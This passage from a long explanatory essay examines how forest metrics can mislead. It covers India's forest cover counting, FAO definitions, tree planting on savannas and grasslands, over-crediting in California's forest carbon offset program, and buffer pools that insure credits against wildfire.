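India did gain dry woodland overall, mostly on government land. *India gained 2.1 million hectares of dry woodland in a decade* (Stafford, 2026), the University of Manchester's account of the study, links the gains on government land to restoration and planting programmes. Outside government land, many of the gains appear to come from commercial timber and tree crops.

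But government land also had 58 percent of the losses, and it contains most of India's remaining native dry woodland. A national total would show a net gain of about 1.8 million hectares, but not the 170,000 hectares lost on government land. A stand that appeared after 2014 is unlikely to make up for the plants and animals lost with a long-established one, and new trees on natural savanna may be damaging that ecosystem.

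The losses are far smaller than the 2010 estimate suggests. But Govindarajulu and his co-authors studied a later decade and only one kind of woodland, and a native stand quickly replaced with a plantation might not register as a loss, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, the newer study suggests that outright clearing of dry woodland is now fairly slow, and that gradual replacement by planted trees may be the larger concern.

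Lele thinks India's counting rule has lasted partly because foresters do the counting. In 1983 the National Remote Sensing Agency produced the country's first satellite maps of forest cover, which showed an 18 percent decline between 1973 and 1982. By his account, state foresters felt threatened and successfully lobbied for the work to go to the Forest Survey, which is run by foresters on loan from the states. This is one critic's account, but it fits Goodhart's observation that an authority responsible for a measure may also want to show success. When the 2025 global assessment ranked India ninth in total forest area, the environment minister called the news a "reason to rejoice".

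### The definition or the headline?

FAO has a strong defence because its own assessment supplied the evidence of natural forest loss. In its reporting guidelines, *Lignes directrices et spécifications FRA 2025* (2023), FAO asks countries to fill in separate tables for total forest area, forest characteristics, forest expansion and deforestation, and tree-covered land that isn't forest, so anyone can look up what happened to natural forest.

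A common definition also lets readers compare countries and years. In the terms for its 2010 assessment, FAO warned that even minor variations in wording raise the risk of inconsistent reporting, but conceded that global definitions are "in a sense compromises". Other bodies rely on the same terms. For example, the UN's *Explanatory notes for reporting* (2025) tell governments to use them when reporting on its global forest goals.

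The comparison is valid only if countries convert their figures properly. India's total in the 2025 assessment is 72.73 million hectares, slightly more than the 71.2 million that the Forest Survey found a few years earlier under its looser rule. Growth since then and clear-cuts that satellites miss might explain the difference, but removing orchards and coffee should lower the total. FAO's reviewers do check how countries apply the definitions.

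Moving the threshold would not help much. If FAO required 40 percent canopy instead of 10, the definition would exclude open dry woodlands but still include dense stands of eucalyptus. Lele argues that any single line between forest and non-forest reflects the benefits its creator cares about, such as timber or wildlife. He wants India to publish each class separately, from nearly untouched forest to cashew plantations, and let users combine them as they need.

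The indicators governments have chosen to measure success can also hide the loss of natural forest. SDG indicator 15.1.1 is forest area as a percentage of land area, and FAO's technical note gives no breakdown of that figure. The note calls the percentage a "rough proxy" for whether a country is conserving or restoring its forests. FAO lists five measures in a second indicator: change in forest area, the mass of living trees above ground, and the shares of forest that are protected, under a management plan, or certified. None separates natural from planted forest. Tree mass would reveal some conversions of natural forest to plantation, but not where the plantation holds as much wood as the forest it replaced.

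The definition still causes one gap. If companies in a country turn 100,000 hectares of old natural forest into rubber plantations while 100,000 hectares of abandoned pasture elsewhere grow into young natural forest, deforestation is zero, the area of natural forest is unchanged and total forest grows by 100,000 hectares. Only the separate figure for primary forest, meaning forest with little sign of human activity, could reveal the loss, and only if the felled forest had qualified as primary. FAO could close this gap without redefining forest by asking countries for the gross area of natural forest they convert to planted forest each year. India's problem is more serious because its total doesn't count natural forest separately, so readers can't work out how much there is.

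### What a definition of degradation would add

Forest can also deteriorate without changing category. If loggers thin a canopy from 90 percent to 11 percent, the land still counts as forest and the recorded forest area doesn't change. Reducing such degradation has been a goal of international agreements for decades, but countries have no common definition of it. FAO's *Advancing the understanding of forest degradation on a global scale* (2025) describes a taskforce of member countries, international organisations and technical experts that FAO set up to write one. The taskforce's proposal has to go through open consultations and then to FAO's Committee on Forestry. In September 2026 FAO was still working on a conceptual definition.

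The amount of forest at stake could be large. Fire, pests, disease and extreme weather damage about 170 million hectares a year, more than 15 times the area deforested, according to Wu, FAO's forestry director. Much of that forest will recover, so it isn't all degraded. Two of the taskforce's harder problems will be deciding how much recovery is enough and measuring degradation. According to *Forest Degradation*, a page from the World Resources Institute's forest review, the decline is often too gradual and subtle to detect easily by satellite, so the institute estimates it from several proxies.

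A shared definition of degradation would at least let countries report the thinned forest. It would also cover the rubber plantation only if the taskforce counted the conversion of natural forest as degradation. The label could also become a target, because restoration money goes to degraded land. A forestry ministry that wanted to replace a poor but recovering natural forest with plantation would have a reason to call the forest degraded first.

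## Planting trees on grasslands and savannas

A forest definition with a low canopy threshold includes a lot of savanna, which is open country with a continuous layer of grass and scattered trees. Because this savanna has much less canopy than a forest in the same climate could have, it looks like degraded forest, and planners who want to restore it plant trees. This is sensible if the land was forest until somebody cleared it, but if the land has been open for thousands of years, the new trees shade out the plants that make it a savanna.

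### What keeps a savanna open

Ecologists use the term old-growth grassland for grasslands and savannas that have stayed open for centuries or longer. Much of the old growth is underground. Long-lived plants store food in thick roots and buried stems, and resprout from them after fire. Many of these plants can't survive in shade, and they return slowly after ploughing or tree planting removes them.

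Rainfall sets an upper limit on tree cover, because few trees survive a long and severe dry season. Below that limit, tree cover depends largely on fire and grazing. Grass grows tall in the rains and then dries out, fuelling fires that kill young trees back to the ground. Few saplings grow tall enough to survive before the next fire. If fires stop for long enough, some do, their crowns close, and their shade suppresses the grass that would have fuelled the next fire. Goats limit tree cover by browsing on saplings, but animals that eat mainly grass remove fuel and can help trees to establish.

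Two neighbouring areas with the same climate and soil can therefore differ greatly in tree cover even if no one has felled any trees. In the parts of India with intermediate water stress, tree cover ranges from almost nothing to 78 percent.

### A map of where trees could grow

Bastin, Finegold and colleagues (2019), in *The global tree restoration potential*, tried to estimate how much tree cover the Earth would have with minimal human activity. They used 78,774 plots in protected areas, where observers had judged tree cover from images. They matched each plot with ten layers of soil and climate data and trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. On plots held back from training, the model explained about 71 percent of the variation in tree cover. They then used it to predict natural tree cover for each roughly one-kilometre square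 of land.

They expressed the result in hectares of canopy, so that a hectare of land with 50 percent tree cover counts as half a hectare. In billions of hectares, the calculation was

4.4 (potential) − 2.8 (existing) − 0.7 (on cropland and in cities) = 0.9

Finally, they multiplied the remaining area by the average carbon stored in each biome (a broad vegetation type such as tropical forest or savanna). This gave 205 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 228 tonnes per hectare of canopy.

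The map shows room for restoration wherever actual tree cover falls short of the predicted cover. The protected areas included savannas, so the model had examples of open land, but it had no data on fire or grazing. Suppose half the protected plots in one climate are savanna with 20 percent tree cover, half are forest with 80 percent, and their soils are similar. The model can then do little better than predict 50 percent for all of them, so an intact savanna appears to be missing 30 percentage points of tree cover. Bastin and colleagues also acknowledge that some protected areas have more trees than expected because they seldom burn, which would raise the predictions further.

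### The objections and the correction

Veldman (2019) and 45 co-authors replied that the estimate of 205 billion tonnes was about five times too large. They argued that the paper had overestimated the likely gain in soil carbon by a factor of two, counted trees in places where a darker surface would warm the climate, and treated grassland and savanna as land in need of restoration. They pointed out that restoring a savanna more often means cutting trees and burning than planting.

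Part of the disagreement is about the carbon already on the land. If a grassland holds 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare, mostly in its soil, and the forest that replaces it holds 180, the gain is 80 tonnes. A calculation that assumes the grassland holds no carbon would put the gain at 180. In *Rethinking global carbon storage potential of trees*, Taylor and Marconi (2020) objected that Bastin's team had made this assumption. They re-estimated the potential from the observed relationship between tree cover and carbon and got 71.7 to 75.7 billion tonnes. They also stress a large uncertainty about soil carbon, so the estimate is less precise than that range suggests.

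*The claim that global tree restoration is our most effective climate change solution* (Lang, 2019), a critical account on a campaign website, quotes several other objections and the reply from Bastin's team. Lewis and his co-authors objected that the carbon figure per hectare was double those already published. The team answered that the earlier studies had used a different definition of forest, and maintained that their "original estimations are accurate". They agreed that planting in some regions could warm the climate by darkening the surface, but said that calculating this effect was beyond the scope of their study. On savannas, they replied that they had mapped where trees can exist without saying where anyone should plant them.

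This defence has some force, since the paper itself warns that restoration must not destroy native grassland. But calling the gap between predicted and actual cover "restoration potential" implies that the land has lost something, and readers who wanted a planting target were likely to take it that way. Lang also quotes Bastin as saying in a publicity video that people can plant trees "everywhere".

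The paper's abstract originally called tree restoration "our most effective climate change solution to date". In October 2019 this was changed to say that it was one of the most effective ways of drawing down carbon, and *Erratum for the Report* (2020) conceded that the original claim was incorrect. By then the paper had helped to inspire a World Economic Forum campaign to plant a trillion trees. *A Big Tech-backed campaign to plant trees might have taken a wrong turn* (Calma, 2024) reports that the campaign's former chief scientific adviser later apparently begged environment ministers to stop planting so many.

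Later studies have estimated slower carbon removal or a smaller area for reforestation. Sterman and Kapmeier (2020) used a climate policy simulator to model planting trees on the full 900 million hectares. The trees removed 348 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (about 95 billion tonnes of carbon) by 2100, which lowered the projected temperature by about a tenth of a degree. Fesenmyer (2025), in *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential*, counted only places where forest is absent but would naturally occur, and added social and ecological safeguards. The largest scenario covered 195 million hectares, 71 to 92 percent less than earlier maps. Excluding open ecosystems explains only part of the difference, because the newer maps also use finer data and more cautious assumptions.

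### Africa's restoration pledges

The African Forest Landscape Restoration Initiative (AFR100), the African counterpart of the Bonn Challenge, began in 2015 with the aim of restoring 100 million hectares by 2030. In *Conflation of reforestation with restoration is widespread* (2024), Parr, te Beest and Stevens examined how much of the pledged land is naturally forest.

National pledges usually give totals without a map, so the team compared each country's pledge with its forest area. They also took project locations from the news organisation Mongabay's database and checked them against biome maps. These maps classify land by the kind of vegetation that belongs there, so a savanna with 15 percent tree cover is classified as savanna, even though it would meet a definition of forest that requires only 10 percent canopy cover.

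*Threat to African tropical grasslands by misguided tree planting, study warns* (Chacko, 2024) reports that thirty-five countries had pledged 133.6 million hectares, of which 70.1 million, or 52.5 percent, was outside forest. Eight countries that the researchers classed as having no forest had pledged 25.9 million hectares. Another 25 million came from countries such as Malawi and Zimbabwe, which had pledged more land than they have forest. *Navigating the Complexity of Forest Landscape Restoration* (Nature-based Solutions Initiative, 2024) reports that 52 percent of the tree-planting projects in the data were in savannas.

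AFR100 told Calma that the analysis was "riddled with a lot of inaccuracies". Its clearest example was the Gambia, which it said was not a member and was far too small to pledge the 4 million hectares attributed to it. That looks like an error, but removing the Gambia would only reduce the non-forest share from 52.5 to about 51 percent.

A more serious objection is that restoring land doesn't always mean turning it into forest. The World Resources Institute, which helped launch AFR100, said the vast majority of affiliated projects add trees to existing cropland. Rwanda's pledge gives this some support, because it covers 85.6 percent of the country's land, and in such a densely farmed country much of that must be fields. A maize field still counts as savanna on a biome map if savanna is the natural vegetation there, so the 70.1 million hectares can't all be intact grassland at risk. Parr replied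 that nearly 60 percent of the agroforestry projects used non-native species, and that adding trees to a non-forest system is not ecological restoration even when it helps farmers.

In its response, *FLR*, the Stockholm International Water Institute (SIWI) argues that Parr's team defined forest too strictly. Burkina Faso, one of the eight countries supposedly without forest, has farmed parklands where people protect scattered trees for food, fodder and medicine. SIWI also points to savannas that need restoring because overgrazing and cultivation have badly eroded them.

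Estimates of how much intact grassland will be lost to plantations therefore still rest on judgement. In Mongabay's *Do tree planting projects on grasslands increase fire risk* (2023), Lars Laestadius, lead author of an early global atlas of restoration opportunities, expected intensive plantations to take only a small fraction. The ecologist William Bond was sceptical, because pine and eucalyptus store carbon faster than native fruit trees and so are likely to attract carbon funding. His colleague Nicola Stevens added that the pledges far exceed the forest land available in Africa, which would push countries to plant on grassland. Parr, Bond and Stevens had all also signed Veldman's critique, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the incentive they describe also favours pine in New Zealand.

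### The case for planting, premise by premise

Anyone who proposes planting trees on open land to slow climate change has to assume that trees can grow there. In the wetter savannas they usually can, and Bastin's map is reasonable evidence of this. Advocates usually also assume that the land has lost trees, since otherwise the planting would not be restoration. A map of potential tree cover can't establish that trees were lost, for the reason given above.

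The planting must then add carbon that stays on the land. Trees normally hold more carbon above ground than grass, but the soil may gain little, and the extra carbon is more exposed to fire. A savanna fire burns mostly grass, which grows back in the next rains, while a plantation fire can release carbon that trees took decades to store. In Mongabay's *To benefit biodiversity, climate, restoring lost forests works best* (2025), Parr warns that adding trees where they are naturally sparse can also increase the risk of fire.

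For planting to help the climate, the stored carbon must also cool it more than the trees warm it. Dry grass and bare soil reflect more sunlight than a dark canopy, so albedo, the fraction of sunlight reflected, falls as the canopy closes. *Limited climate change mitigation potential through forestation of the vast dryland regions* (Rohatyn et al., 2022) compared the two effects on 448 million hectares of dryland that could support new forest. By 2100 the trees would take up 32.3 billion tonnes of carbon, but 22.6 billion of those tonnes would be needed to cancel the warming from the darker surface. The remaining 9.7 billion equals about one year of current emissions. Counting only carbon would put the benefit at more than three times its real size, even if every tree survived. The problem is worse in the far north, where trees cover snow that would otherwise reflect sunlight, and Russia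 and Canada together hold about a quarter of the 0.9 billion hectares in Bastin's estimate.

Finally, the climate benefit has to outweigh what people and wildlife lose. Dense stands of trees draw more water from the soil than grass does, and Parr warns that they can reduce drinking water and interfere with cattle ranching. But SIWI notes that well-managed scattered trees help rain soak into the ground, so a few trees on a bare, eroded field may improve the water supply where a plantation would reduce it.

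Species losses can be severe even where nobody plants trees. In *The biodiversity cost of carbon sequestration in tropical savanna*, Abreu and colleagues (2017) studied savanna in Brazil's Cerrado where managers had suppressed fire and forest had spread into the grass. The land had gained 1.2 tonnes of carbon per hectare per year since 1986. Where forest had completely taken over, there were 27 percent fewer plant species and 35 percent fewer ant species. Among savanna specialists, the declines were 67 percent for plants and 86 percent for ants. The overall declines are smaller because they include species that can live in forest. These were native trees spreading by themselves, so a plantation of pine or eucalyptus would probably be no better for savanna species.

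On dry land, the carbon benefit of planting trees seems too small to justify the loss of savanna, after subtracting the warming from a darker surface. If the benefit were large, there would be a strong argument for giving up some savanna for carbon, because a warming climate threatens savannas too. The case for planting is much better on land that people cleared of forest, where trees can restore the earlier habitat as well as store carbon.

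### Telling old grassland from cleared forest

Present tree cover does not show whether a grassland is ancient or grew after forest was recently cleared, so ecologists look for evidence of the land's history. Old maps and photographs may cover a century or so. For longer periods, pollen and charcoal in lake mud show which plants grew nearby and how often they burned. Soil carbon is also useful because most tropical grasses take up slightly more carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, than trees do. If the deep, old soil carbon has the signature of grass, the land was probably open long before recent clearing. Grassland on recently felled forest also tends to have widespread, fast-spreading species, whereas many plants of old grassland grow slowly from large underground organs, and some occur nowhere else.

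Historical evidence doesn't always point to a single natural state. Agarwala, Komanduri and colleagues (2026), in *Restoration goals*, pooled studies of past vegetation in Central India, where officials often treat savanna as degraded forest and plant trees on it. They found that both low and high tree cover had existed there since the early Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago. Rainfall and fire together explained which one occurred, and sites switched between them over periods of roughly 40 to 220 years.

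Many ecologists think savanna and forest are alternative stable states, each of which maintains itself until a large disturbance. Agarwala and colleagues saw patterns that suggested this but found no statistical evidence for it, and the frequent switching between savanna and forest is evidence against it. They conclude that restoration in Central India should preserve the land's ability to move between open and wooded conditions. A fixed tree-cover target, whether high or low, would work against that.

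Experts also disagree about which maps to trust. Parr suspects that biome maps underestimate savanna, while SIWI thinks her team's use of them overlooks wooded farmland and real degradation. Satellite maps of forest don't resolve this disagreement, especially in dry regions. Mongabay India cites a comparison of ten global forest datasets that agreed on only 26 percent of the area mapped as forest, with particularly poor agreement where tree cover is sparse.

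Degraded open land can be repaired without planting trees. People have restored grassland at Banni in Gujarat and Kalpavalli in Andhra Pradesh, and Mongabay India notes that controlling grazing and the cutting of wood and fodder is often enough. Such work adds little to India's forest statistics, and the country has no systematic grassland monitoring that would record it. If a forestry department plants eucalyptus on grassland used by blackbuck and the great Indian bustard, the official figures will show a gain in forest cover but no loss of grassland.

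## Carbon credits measured against a regional average

A count of forest hectares can record the loss of a grassland as a gain. California's carbon market avoids this problem because it counts tonnes of carbon and gives most of its forest credits to forests that were already standing. Independent verifiers check the tree measurements, but the baseline is much harder to check.

### Why the baseline matters so much

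The California Air Resources Board runs a cap-and-trade program that limits emissions from sources producing about 75 percent of the state's greenhouse gases. A refinery under the cap can use carbon credits to cover up to 6 percent of its emissions from 2026 to 2030. Each credit lets it emit one tonne more than the cap would otherwise allow. If a forest owner earned the credit by sparing trees that loggers would have cut, the carbon kept in the trees offsets the extra tonne. But if nobody was going to cut the trees, the credit is not additional, and the refinery's extra tonne leaves the climate worse off than if the credit had never been issued.

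California law requires every credit to be additional, and the state's regulations require a conservative baseline, one more likely to understate the climate benefit than overstate it.

The first large offset programs, such as the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, let each project argue for its own baseline. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022) write in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* that such claims are hard to evaluate and easy to exaggerate. Several earlier studies found serious over-crediting. Regulators responded with standard rules for calculating every project's baseline. California adopted this approach for forests in 2011.

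A standard rule stops developers from inventing their own method, but it is bound to be too generous to some forests and too strict with others. Joining is voluntary, and owners know more about their land than the regulator does. The owners whom the rule favours have the most reason to join. When mainly these owners enrol, which is called adverse selection, a rule that is right on average can be too generous to most of the people who use it. The marsh owners in the first section did the same thing when they sold only their overrated marshes.

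### How California's rule works

Most of the forest credits go to "improved forest management", which means changing how an existing forest is run so that it holds more carbon, for example by waiting longer between harvests. The Board issues most of these credits soon after a project enrols. Before deductions, the number of these upfront credits is

acres × (carbon per acre at enrolment − average carbon per acre in the baseline over 100 years)

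with carbon in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The owner, usually with a specialist developer, models a century of logging and regrowth to produce the baseline. The modelled logging has to be legal and financially feasible. In addition, the baseline average can't fall below "common practice", the average carbon per acre on US Forest Service survey plots in broadly similar forest in the same region. Without this floor, an owner could claim that they would otherwise have cut down everything.

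Badgley and colleagues found that 89 percent of the projects they analysed had a baseline within 5 percent of common practice, the regional average that serves as the floor. The median difference was zero. An owner's upfront credits therefore depend almost entirely on how far the forest's carbon exceeds that average.

Upfront credits for improved forest management made up 121 million of the roughly 193 million credits of all kinds that the Board had issued by September 2020. Projects also earn credits each year as their trees grow, but in California the first issue was on average 26.5 times as large as each later annual one, according to *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits of California forest carbon offset projects* (Coffield, Vo and colleagues, 2022).

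Paying early helps cover the cost of surveys and rewards owners for protecting forests that hold unusually large amounts of carbon. But it also makes an owner's largest payment depend on the forest's condition on the day it enrols.

### An ordinary forest in the Southern Cascades

The protocol's Southern Cascades region runs from near the Pacific coast to the foothills of the Sierra Nevada. It combines three smaller areas that the Forest Service had mapped separately because their climate and vegetation differ. Common practice for mixed conifer forest across the region is 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre. The table shows what this means for a 10,000-acre forest (about 4,000 hectares) that holds exactly the average amount of carbon for its own area and whose owner claims the lowest baseline allowed.

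| Part of the region | Average carbon dioxide (tonnes per acre) | Difference from common practice | Upfront credits before deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetter western part | 150.5 | +28.7 | 287,000 |
| First drier part | 120.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Second drier part | 100.6 | −21.2 | 0 |

The western owner can claim 287,000 credits for a forest that is typical of its area, without changing how they manage it. At the 2020 market price of $13.67 a credit, these would be worth about $3.9 million.

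The average is too low for the west and too high for the driest part, but these errors don't cancel across the region. Participation is voluntary, and owners below the average earn no upfront credits but don't have to pay for the shortfall. Nothing therefore offsets the surplus credits in the west, where most of the region's projects are.

The Climate Action Reserve, the nonprofit registry that drew these regions, had set itself a rule that combining areas should not change common practice by more than 10 percent. Badgley and colleagues calculate a change of 19 percent for the western part.

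### Comparing like with like

To measure how much such averages had distorted the whole program, Badgley and colleagues copied data by hand from the public records of 65 projects, which had earned 102.1 million upfront credits. They first checked that they could reproduce the number of credits the Board had issued. They then trained a classifier to match each project's mix of tree species to one of the Forest Service's forest types. Finally, they averaged the carbon on survey plots of the matching types in the same region and recalculated each project's credits with this average as the floor.

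They estimate that the Board issued 30.0 million credits too many, or 29.4 percent of those they analysed. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 20.5 to 38.6 million. The estimate is net of the shortfall at projects that received too few credits.

Project ACR189, in the Southern Cascades, is 49 percent tanoak, a hardwood with little commercial value, and 26 percent Douglas fir, measured by the cross-section of the trunks. Tanoak forest in the region averages 192.4 tonnes per acre and Douglas fir forest 122.5, but the common practice figure also includes ponderosa pine forest on drier ground, which averages only 60.4. With the species-matched average, the project would have received 135,869 fewer credits, about half its total.

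The rules allowed the developer of CAR1183, a conifer forest in the mountains of New Mexico, to enrol it as pinyon and juniper woodland, which is sparse and scrubby. The protocol then set common practice for that woodland at zero, so any forest in the category would have earned upfront credits for all its carbon. The project received 4.4 million credits, although it held less carbon than the average for its actual species, so Badgley and colleagues count all of them as excess. The Board later raised the common practice figure from zero to 8.74 tonnes per acre. The project accounts for about a seventh of the estimated excess. Without it, roughly 26 percent of the remaining credits would still be excess, so the overall finding doesn't depend on this project.

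According to this method, a few projects received too few credits. Several are on the northern California coast and have a lot of tanoak, partly because loggers have removed the more valuable conifers. The classifier treats them as tanoak forest, which averages less carbon there than the redwood and Douglas fir that may eventually grow back. Badgley and colleagues suspect that they overstated these projects' under-crediting, which would mean the net excess is larger than they estimated.

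The estimate leaves out perhaps the largest question, which is whether owners would have logged their land without the program. ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond* (2021) explains that the researchers assumed every owner would have, and corrected only how far logging could have reduced the carbon in their forests. If some owners would never have logged heavily, their remaining credits are also excess, and the 30.0 million doesn't include them.

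### Did enrolled forests change?

Coffield and colleagues looked for signs that owners had changed how they managed their forests. They used maps made from satellite images and survey plots to compare all 37 projects in California with three sets of other private forest: a two-kilometre belt around each project, the wider region, and land with a similar climate and productivity.

Before the program began, coastal forests that later enrolled were gaining carbon at about 1 percent a year, as were the surrounding private forests. This growth is hard to reconcile with a baseline that assumes owners would otherwise have cut their forests down to the regional average for carbon. Coffield and colleagues found no evidence that enrolled forests were generally at risk of such cutting.

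They then compared the years before and after enrolment for the 16 projects that had started by 2014. In their main dataset, carbon built up more slowly after enrolment in 12 of them, and none showed a statistically significant increase. One project showed a significant increase in a second dataset. Logging did not fall on most of the enrolled land.

The choice of land also casts doubt on the credits. Green Diamond, a timber company, drew the intricate boundary of its project around stands where tanoak held 35 percent of the carbon and redwood 4 percent. On the rest of its land, tanoak held 18 percent and redwood 25 percent. A company has little reason to log tanoak, so it gives up little revenue by promising to leave it standing. Sierra Pacific Industries, another timber company, enrolled or proposed land that it had logged 27 percent more between 1986 and 2012 than its other California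 land. Such land may now earn credits for regrowth that would have happened anyway.

These tests have limits. The researchers had only three to five years of carbon data after enrolment, a short period for a forest that its owner might otherwise have logged in year 20. The maps also underestimate carbon in very dense forest, and the projects' own reports show carbon building up 2.4 times as fast as the maps do. This bias should affect neighbouring forests similarly, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute figures. Slower growth after enrolment proves little by itself, because growth also slowed outside the projects during years of drought, fire and disease. The over-crediting paper shares three authors with this one, though the two use different methods and mostly different data.

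*Little evidence of management change in California's forest offset program* (Stapp and colleagues, 2023) examined whether projects had reduced the kinds of forest disturbance that release carbon. In *Are Carbon Offsets Actually Working*, an interview from the Public Policy Institute of California, one of the researchers says they found very little evidence that most projects had changed their management. The study covered timber companies, family forests and tribal lands, among others. Pinto (2023) reports in *Academics once again find California forest offset protocol lacks additionality* that the Board saw potential biases in the study. The study also came early in the projects' century-long commitments, and some good long-term management, such as thinning, disturbs the forest at first.

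Anderson, Field and Mach were more favourable in an earlier study, *Forest offsets partner climate-change mitigation with conservation* (2017). They reasoned that joining the program is more likely to change what an owner does if the owner is already logging. According to REDD-Monitor's *California's forest offsets do not address climate change* (2017), they found that most improved forest management projects were logging when they began, and took this as a sign of additionality. Coffield and colleagues instead interpret heavy logging before enrolment as a sign that the forest is recovering. Either interpretation could be right, because an owner who is logging is willing to cut trees but may have little left to sell for decades after cutting the best ones. Records of logging after enrolment are better evidence, and so far they show little change.

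### The regulator's and developers' replies

The Board defended its rule in *California's Compliance Offset Program* (California Air Resources Board, 2021), objecting that the species-matched averages use fewer survey plots, so their uncertainty is unknown and may be high. Best (2021) made the same point in *"Massive Over-Crediting" of California's forest offsets?*, writing for the Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group that helped design the rule and has developed projects under it. She suggested the error might be as large as plus or minus 100 percent.

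This criticism is fair for some individual projects. The interval for one spruce forest in Alaska runs from substantial under-crediting to substantial over-crediting. But Badgley and colleagues calculated the uncertainty from the survey data, and even the low end of their interval for the whole program is 20.5 million excess credits. Using fewer plots also doesn't always make an average less certain, because plots of similar forest vary less. The interval for the whole program does leave out errors from the classifier, which sometimes assigns the wrong forest type.

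The Board also complained that the study ignored the difference between productive and poor ground, for which the protocol has separate common practice values. This seems at least partly mistaken. Badgley and colleagues scaled each project's existing common practice figure by the ratio between their average and the Board's, so a figure for productive ground should stay higher than one for poor ground.

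Another objection was that the study left out the legal and financial limits on logging. If those limits often mattered, baselines would sit at various levels above the floor, but nearly all sit on it. The financial test is also weak. CarbonPlan, the research group behind the over-crediting study, notes in its letter *November 2022 workshop on the forest carbon offsets program* (2022) that a baseline needs only to make a profit on paper and need not resemble what a timber company would normally do. The letter quotes Jim Hourdequin, chief executive of Lyme Timber, who called the harvest reductions "largely theoretical" and said that many enrolled properties would be difficult to log down to common practice. By his analysis, the rule would give his company more than twice the credits that its usual management would justify.

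The legal limit did not account for every restriction on logging. In one project, Lyme Timber claimed that it would otherwise have logged heavily on land where a conservation agreement already ruled out logging. The 2011 and 2014 versions of the protocol allowed such claims. Washington State removed this exemption when it adopted California's forest rules.

The Board sees the clustering of baselines at common practice as a sign that the rule works. The Climate Trust's *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022), a developer's account, likewise calls common practice an effective floor. The floor does prevent larger claims, but if nearly every owner claims the lowest baseline allowed, any error in the floor directly changes the number of credits. CarbonPlan reports that at least one developer uses optimisation software to find the most profitable baseline the rules permit. A baseline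 chosen to maximise credits is not a forecast of what the owner would do.

Both the Board and the Climate Trust call the crediting conservative, and the Board points to deductions for measurement error and for logging that moves elsewhere. Badgley and colleagues included those deductions when they recalculated the credits, so the 30.0 million already accounts for them. Projects also put some credits into a buffer pool, which is meant to cover fires and other later losses, discussed in the next section.

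Best's strongest argument is that a forest under no immediate threat may still be logged later. She points out that profitable, legal logging has reduced carbon on most commercial forest land, and that a well-stocked forest can change hands or lose its protection when prices rise. An owner who enrols must keep the credited carbon in place for 100 years. Some forests that nobody was about to log in 2015 would surely have lost trees by 2060, and studies covering less than a decade can't detect the benefit of preventing that loss. But the Board issues the upfront credits immediately, and refineries can use them right away. Justifying a regional-average baseline for almost every project would require far more future logging than anyone has demonstrated.

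The Board's other defences don't address the number of credits. It says that a court upheld its method for determining additionality, but that ruling concerns whether the method is lawful. It also notes that the state doesn't subtract credits from its official emissions record. The record will therefore include the refinery's extra tonne, but the refinery will still have emitted it.

### Better averages and their limits

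Narrower averages would have prevented the worst cases above. Best suggests adding more survey plots and using a federal vegetation map where data are sparse. This seems sensible whether or not one accepts her view of the study. Badgley and colleagues also propose a discount for expected adverse selection, regular checks on who is enrolling, and evaluation by people with no financial stake. They accept that some kinds of forest may have too few comparable plots to earn upfront credits.

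Better maps could make the problem worse if only the developers use them. Ground surveys are expensive, which has probably kept developers from searching for pockets of carbon-rich forest. CarbonPlan warns that a developer with a cheap and detailed carbon map could find tanoak stands with far more carbon than the regional average, look up their owners and offer them credits for leaving the trees alone. The credits could then represent less real benefit than today's, even though the carbon would be measured more accurately.

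Coffield and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed baseline with a group of similar forests outside the program, whose carbon is tracked over the same years. If those forests kept growing, the baseline would rise. Owners could not know the baseline in advance, so it would be harder for them to choose land that was certain to beat it. But an owner who had already decided never to log would still look better than neighbours who did, and would earn credits for a decision that the program had not influenced. A project-by-project review could ask about that decision, but only the owner, who would receive the credits, knows the answer.

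A standard rule can also deny upfront credits to owners who provide a real climate benefit. An owner in the driest part of the Southern Cascades who was about to log, and who stops because of the program, gets no upfront credits if the forest starts below the regional average. Under the formula, the money goes to the ordinary forest in the west instead.

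## Insuring forest carbon against wildfire

With an accurate baseline, a regulator would know how much extra carbon a forest holds today, but not how long that carbon will stay there. Carbon dioxide from a refinery affects the atmosphere for hundreds to thousands of years. If the trees behind a credit burn after ten years, the credit has only delayed the release of their carbon while allowing the refinery to emit.

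Permanence is the requirement that credited carbon stay out of the air long enough to justify the emission it offsets. California law requires permanence but doesn't define it, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) has interpreted it as at least 100 years. Private carbon programs tend to require 20 to 40 years. A reversal is the escape of credited carbon before the required period ends.

### From contribution to cancellation

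An owner who causes a reversal, for instance by logging too much, has to replace the credits. For losses outside the owner's control, the Board cancels credits from a buffer pool, a shared reserve to which every project contributes part of the credits it earns. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley and colleagues, 2022) gives the shares under the current protocol, which dates from 2015.

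| Risk | Share of a project's credits |
|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2 to 4 percent (less with active fire management) |
| Disease and insects | 3 percent |
| Wind, ice, floods and other natural disasters | 3 percent |
| Bankruptcy and other financial or management risks | 1 to 9 percent |

After a fire, the owner surveys the damage and submits an independently verified estimate. The Board then cancels one buffer credit for each tonne lost, up to the number of credits the project had received. Any credit in the pool can cover any type of loss. Credits that refineries have already bought stay valid, because carbon stored in trees elsewhere now backs them.

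For example, the 2021 Bootleg Fire burned nearly 100,000 acres of Klamath East, an offset project in southern Oregon. *Think twice before resurrecting burned offset projects* (Badgley, 2024) reports that the project had received 1.14 million credits and put 0.21 million of them into the buffer pool. The Board approved the project's termination in 2024 and cancelled 1.14 million buffer credits, so the pool lost 0.93 million more than the project had contributed. The owner kept the proceeds from the 0.93 million credits it had not put into the pool, worth about $14 million at average prices. Large payouts to one member are normal in insurance, and the pool's solvency depends on whether all the contributions together can cover a century of losses.

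### The 2022 audit

By January 2022 projects had contributed 31.0 million credits, about 6 million of them for wildfire. Six projects had burned badly. The Board had verified the losses at two and cancelled 1.1 million credits. Badgley and his co-authors estimated the losses at the other four by applying tree death rates from satellite maps of the fire to the carbon each project had last reported. They then subtracted the carbon that salvaged timber would keep in wood products. For two projects without such a map, they used death rates from an earlier fire in similar forest.

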